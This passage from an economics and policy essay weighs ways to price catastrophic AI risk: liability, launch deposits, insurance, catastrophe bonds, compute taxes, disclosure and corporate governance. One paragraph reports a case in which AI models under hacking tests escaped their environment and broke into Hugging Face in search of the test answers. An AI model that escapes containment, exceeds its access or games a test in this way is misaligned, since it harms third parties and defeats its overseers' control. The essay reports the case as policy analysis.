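The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out. The developer launches whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system has a 99% chance of being safe, the prize is $40 billion, launching costs $10 billion, and a catastrophe would cost each developer $5 trillion. The expected payoff is −$20.4 billion from launching and −$50 billion from letting the rival launch. Both developers would be better off if neither launched, yet each would rather launch than let the rival do so. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". This region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

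An internal price doesn't help in this model. A developer that counted the harm to both sides would have to put the same $100 billion price on its own launch and on its rival's. The difference is zero, as marginal risk was for the five equally careless developers in the earlier example.

A high price can even speed up the race. Suppose the developer thinks its own system has a 99% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 98% chance. Launching first seems to save it $50 billion in expected losses. The more it cares about avoiding a catastrophe, the more reason it has to hurry. Tan notes that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified their work in roughly this way.

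The result depends on the assumption that if one developer waits, the other will launch a system that is just as dangerous. If the rival would have taken another month anyway, a month's delay lowers the risk for everyone and the catastrophe no longer cancels out. Second place is also worth a lot in today's market, where several developers have large sales. If the loser in the example could expect 30% of the prize, the prize needed to give either developer a reason to race would rise from about $10 billion to about $25 billion. So the model describes a worst case, which may become more realistic if developers come to believe one of them will win everything.

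One of Tan's remedies is a windfall clause, an agreement to share the winner's profits. In the example, guaranteeing the loser about 45% of the prize would be enough to keep the developers from launching until the prize justified the risk to both of them.

### Money posted before a launch

Liability for human extinction wouldn't deter a company, because no one would be left to collect the money. Tan therefore also proposes collecting it in advance. A developer would place a large deposit with an independent custodian before launching. It would lose the deposit if it launched without a safety certificate from an independent body, whether or not any harm followed.

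Tan calculates that the deposit would have to be 2D, because two developers each stand to lose D. That is $10 trillion in the example, and Tan accepts that nobody could post it. However, the calculation assumes that the developer loses the deposit only if the system proves unsafe, which has a 1% chance here. Under the rule that Tan describes in words, a developer that launches without a certificate is certain to lose it. A much smaller deposit would then have the same effect:

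Deposit = 2 × (1 − π) × D

This comes to $100 billion, the risk charge for the launch when both developers' losses count. If the prize were only $40 billion, a deposit of $30 billion would be enough to make the developer wait.

The scheme depends on who certifies the developers. A lax certifier would make the deposit meaningless, and a strict one might lead a developer to treat the deposit as an entry fee. Tan acknowledges that a developer might rationally forfeit the deposit if losing the race meant losing everything. The rule would also have to cover foreign competitors, which is difficult when the race is partly between the United States and China.

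### What a bankrupt company can pay

Ordinary liability works after the harm. A court decides what the damage was worth, and until then the company makes its own estimate of the probability. But a company can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is worth at most

Expected liability = Δp × (the smaller of the damage and the company's assets)

A million deaths valued at $14.2 million each come to $14.2 trillion. A company with $300 billion of assets could pay about 2% of that. If a release adds 1 in 100,000 to the probability of such an event, the threat of liability should make the company willing to spend up to $3 million to avoid the added risk, while the risk charge would be $142 million.

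Insolvency matters less for smaller disasters. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) considers a bill of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover. This would not bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, which each have net assets in the hundreds of billions. Trout thought start-ups such as Anthropic were more fragile, though they have grown quickly since. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 but a net loss of $80.7 billion, according to EconoTimes. Liability could therefore work reasonably well for an accident that killed a thousand people, which would cost $14.2 billion, but it would do very little for one that killed a million.

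One way around the cap is to make companies pay for near misses while they still have money. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes holding developers liable for actual catastrophes and for events that "easily could have caused" one. Victims would not need to prove carelessness, and only the developer would be liable. The law would also limit total liability, since Trout thinks a limit much above about $200 billion would not make anyone more careful.

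Suppose one in 1,000 near misses would have turned into the $14.2 trillion disaster. Charging $14.2 billion for every near miss would give the company the same expected cost as full liability for the disaster, in amounts that a large developer could pay. But someone has to estimate that probability, and if the court put it at 1 in 10,000, the charge would fall to $1.42 billion. Companies would have a strong reason to hide near misses, so the rule would have to require reporting.

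A case from July 2026 shows what a near-miss rule would add. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability with their safety restrictions switched off. The models escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of the test answers. They touched no customer data. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of what the models had done and for $100 million worth of computing power to use for shared defences, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote. Ordinary damages would depend on Hugging Face's actual losses, which seem to have been small. Under a near-miss rule, the harm the same models could have done to a hospital or a power company would also count.

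Other developers could also cover the damages that a bankrupt one can't pay. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes dividing the unpaid damages among them according to how risky each one is. If a disaster cost $500 billion and the developer responsible could pay only $200 billion, the others would owe $300 billion between them, and a developer with a third of their combined risk score would owe $100 billion. That developer would have a strong reason to find out how its rivals test their models, and it would understand the answers better than most regulators would.

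Friedman would normally make the responsible company exhaust its own assets first, so that no company took more risks in the hope that rivals would pay. The weaker part of the plan is the risk score, which Friedman suggests calculating from measures of a developer's size, such as computing power, model size and revenue. A company that bought a better filter against biological weapons would owe as much as before, unless the formula also included test results. The very worst events would also use up the whole industry's money. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

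### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

Insurance turns a rare, enormous loss into a yearly premium. It also leaves the risk estimate to an insurer, which loses money if the estimate is too low.

American nuclear power is the usual model. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor owners to carry insurance and had the government cover part of the losses beyond it. The insurers formed a pool, which sends engineers to inspect each reactor and adjusts its premium based on what they find. Trout cites evidence that these adjustments agree with the regulator's reports and with the industry's private safety index.

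The insurers may also have estimated the risk better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they were allowing for one serious accident every 400 reactor-years. The main official study had estimated one every 20,000. Trout reports that a 1992 analysis of actual incidents found the insurers' estimate was closer.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because premiums include profit and a margin for uncertainty, so working backwards from them exaggerates how likely the insurers thought an accident was. The worldwide record up to 2011, about one severe accident per 5,000 reactor-years, is closer to the official figure than to the insurers', although it counts only the three worst sites and includes many years after owners had improved their reactors. The insurers were probably right to distrust the official figure, but they may have overestimated the risk.

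Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its accidents. It reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections and conditions prevent more harm than this carelessness causes. Trout finds this most likely for catastrophes that hurt outsiders, where the insurer has few customers, specialises in their industry and has little competition. An insurer that pays for safety research in a crowded market helps its rivals, who can then offer the same customers a lower premium. Mutual insurers, which their customers own, have the best record.

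Nuclear owners also police each other. Owners insured by the industry's mutual insurer must belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. Trout recounts that the institute once got a utility's two top executives dismissed by showing the utility's board and the regulator the warnings the executives had ignored.

For AI, Trout recommends that the law require only the few leading developers to buy insurance, and only against specified catastrophes. The cover would be at least about $2 billion, with no exclusion for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Developers could not use a captive, which is an insurance company that a business owns and that insures only its owner. (Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though it did not fund the research.)

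Insurers told Trout that cover of a few hundred million dollars might cost 6–10% of the policy limit each year, and that few would sell much more than $500 million. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. Even a premium that large would not affect a company's decision about a particular release unless the premium depended on that decision or the insurer refused cover without certain safeguards.

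Insurers are currently moving away from covering AI risk. By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies, according to reporting that CSIS cites. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Specialist insurers offer at most $25–50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for new kinds of AI risk, while Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe.

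CSIS doubts that the nuclear model would transfer easily to AI. The United States has roughly a hundred reactors at known sites under one regulator, whereas a single faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. This is a good objection to insuring every business that uses AI, but a much weaker one to Trout's plan, which would cover a handful of developers.

Cyber insurance is a more worrying precedent. CSIS summarises research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price, asked shallow questions about security and routinely reimbursed ransoms. The insurers had no good way to inspect their customers' systems. An AI insurer that knew only what a developer chose to tell it would probably do no better.

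Insurers can also price only the dangers they have thought of. Before September 11, 2001, they usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19, but insurers covering business interruption had not expected long lockdowns and lost heavily.

### Catastrophe bonds with a safety surcharge

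When a risk is too large for insurers, investors can sometimes take it instead. In a catastrophe bond, they put money into a separate legal entity and receive a high rate of interest. If a specified disaster happens, the money pays for the damage and the investors lose it. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes the same for AI developers. It assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money each year and would want four to six times that amount on top, because the risk is new and hard to model:

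Annual cost = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the money invested

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support bonds worth about $350–500 million. The proposal would also add a surcharge based on an independent index of each developer's safety practices, so careless developers would pay more.

The incentive would be small at first. Suppose a poor safety score raised the interest on a $100 million bond from 10% to 14%. The developer would pay an extra $4 million a year, which is not enough to make it buy the $50 million filter from the earlier example. The proposal describes a market that could reach $3–5 billion within years, and at that size the surcharge would start to influence developers' decisions.

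A bond of this kind also has a different effect from Tan's deposit, although Tan calls one version of the deposit a "catastrophe bond". A developer that breaks Tan's rule loses its own money, whereas with an ordinary catastrophe bond the investors bear the loss and the developer is better protected against lawsuits. Unless the surcharge responds quickly to what the developer does, the bond could make the developer less careful.

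The interest rate would still be useful information, since investors would have their own money at stake. But it would reflect both how likely they think a disaster is and how much they dislike the risk. That dislike could be strong, because a major AI disaster would probably also hit their technology shares at the same time. The bond must also define what counts as a disaster. Waiting for a court to assign blame could take years, while an automatic trigger, such as an AI system acquiring resources above some limit, might miss the catastrophe that actually happens. And $500 million would cover only about 35 deaths at $14.2 million each.

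### Taxes need something to measure

A tax has the advantage that every developer in the country must pay it. Faivre and Cen point out that the US Congress can pass tax laws by a simple majority, while most other bills need more votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. Governments already have staff to collect taxes and audit companies.

Tax officials need something to measure, and they can't easily measure the probability of a catastrophe. Electricity is easy to meter, and Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied to data centres' use of it.

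A government could tax computing power instead of risk itself, because the most capable models need a lot of it. At a 5% rate, a $1 billion training run would cost an extra $50 million whether or not the developer planned to install any safeguards, and safety researchers would pay the tax on their experiments too. The tax would encourage smaller models, which may well reduce risk, but it would give developers no reason to make a model of a given size safer. A rebate for passing independent tests would help. Developers could still avoid the tax by moving their computing abroad.

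A government insurance scheme would be closer to a risk charge. Trout suggests that the government could cover the disasters that no private insurer will, and charge developers premiums that reflect the risk. For events that would leave nobody to compensate, the premium would in effect be a tax. The government would have to estimate the probabilities that insurers found too hard to estimate. Trout hopes that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, might eventually help. They would be least useful for estimating the risk of extinction, because nobody would survive to collect on a winning bet.

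### Publishing the price and checking the probability

Governments could also let developers set their own price and require them to disclose it. Accounting rules already do this for carbon. The IFRS climate standard, which applies where governments have adopted it, requires a company to disclose whether and how it uses an internal carbon price in its decisions and, if it uses one, the price per tonne.

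A similar rule for AI could require each large developer to report its value per death, the catastrophes it includes, whether it uses absolute or marginal risk, and how many decisions the charge has changed. The number of changed decisions matters most. ExxonMobil published a carbon cost of $80 a ton for 2040 while its planners used about $5 for an oil sands project, so a rule that required only the price would have revealed very little.

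Such a rule would also protect honest developers, because a company that has priced deaths would stand out less in court if every company had to answer. Some developers would probably respond with a very low price or none at all, but investors and lawmakers would learn something from that too.

Publishing the value per death doesn't help much if the company can choose any probability. Outsiders can now see more of the evidence behind those probabilities. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six members of METR's staff access similar to its own employees', and it compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The groups can publish independently within an agreed scope,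 but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates these evaluators' independence, because they work inside the companies by agreement, and a company can ask them to leave in a way that a bank can't ask its examiners.

Redactions can also force readers to take an outside reviewer's conclusion largely on trust. In its November report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR noted that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason, that the evidence could help other developers move faster, is a fair concern. A risk estimate would be easier to publish. METR could report that it put the risk added by a release at between 1 and 10 in 100,000, and that the company's estimate was 2 in 100,000, without revealing how the model was built.

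### Who could make the company obey its own price

A company that sets its shadow price honestly will sometimes find that it should give up $100 million for the sake of strangers, and whether it does so depends on who controls the company.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that directors of such a corporation may pursue shareholders' financial interests alongside its stated mission and the interests of people it affects. So the directors could lawfully adopt a shadow price even if it cost shareholders money. But the law does not require them to, and, as Anthropic acknowledges in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it does not make them directly accountable to the public.

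Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance these interests. At a listed company, they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A charity could buy that many shares and sue on behalf of everyone else, but it would probably lose, because the law protects directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has much more power, because it chooses most of Anthropic's directors. According to the company's share-sale filing, the trustees may not directly own Anthropic shares. Anthropic describes the trust's role as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. The trustees could choose directors who insisted on a price, and they already vote on some decisions that rely on marginal risk.

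A single share, held through the seven co-founders' holding company, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Public shareholders therefore can't force Anthropic to adopt or drop a high price on catastrophic risk by voting. They can sell their shares, which would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and to pay its staff in stock. The founders lose their majority if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, although an amendment could change it.

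OpenAI's structure provides a somewhat firmer legal basis for a shadow price that costs shareholders money. A nonprofit foundation appoints the board of the business, and the foundation's safety committee can halt a release. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. A director who voted to delay a release by a month for safety reasons would not have to show that the delay was worth $100 million to shareholders, and the attorney general could enforce the agreement.

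In both companies, a small group of people could enforce a price even if investors objected, but no one in the group is required to. The people who would die in a catastrophe have no vote in the decision.

### Where a usable number could come from

Each of these mechanisms would give quite different help to a developer that wanted to base its internal price on something other than its own opinion.

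| Mechanism | Number it could supply | What the number leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Expected damages | Losses larger than the company's assets |
| Deposit before launch | The sum at stake for an uncertified launch | Differences in risk between certified launches |
| Insurance | The probability of a large claim, inferred from the premium | Losses above the policy limit |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors' price for one defined disaster | Disasters that don't meet the definition |
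| Tax on computing power | A cost per unit of computing | How safe the model is |
| Disclosure rule | Other developers' values per death | The probability |
| Evaluators inside the company | A second estimate of the probability | The value of the harm |

Insurance would be most useful for a release decision, because the developer could ask for one quote for releasing now and another for waiting. Suppose a $2 billion policy cost $80 million if the developer released a model now and $76 million if it waited a month. If half the premium covers expected claims, the $4 million difference represents $2 million of expected payouts, or an extra 1-in-1,000 chance of a full claim. If disasters of that size cause $10 billion of harm on average, the risk charge for releasing now is $10 million.

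Insurers' quotes would provide almost no information about the million-death attack, because an insurer that pays at most $2 billion loses the same amount whether the damage is $2 billion or $14.2 trillion. Hardly anyone sells such a policy today.

The evaluators are already in place and have seen more of the evidence than any insurer has. They can use a government figure for the value per death, and they don't need to produce a precise probability. If a month's delay costs $100 million, they would only need to judge whether releasing now adds more or less than about 7 in a million to the probability of a catastrophe.
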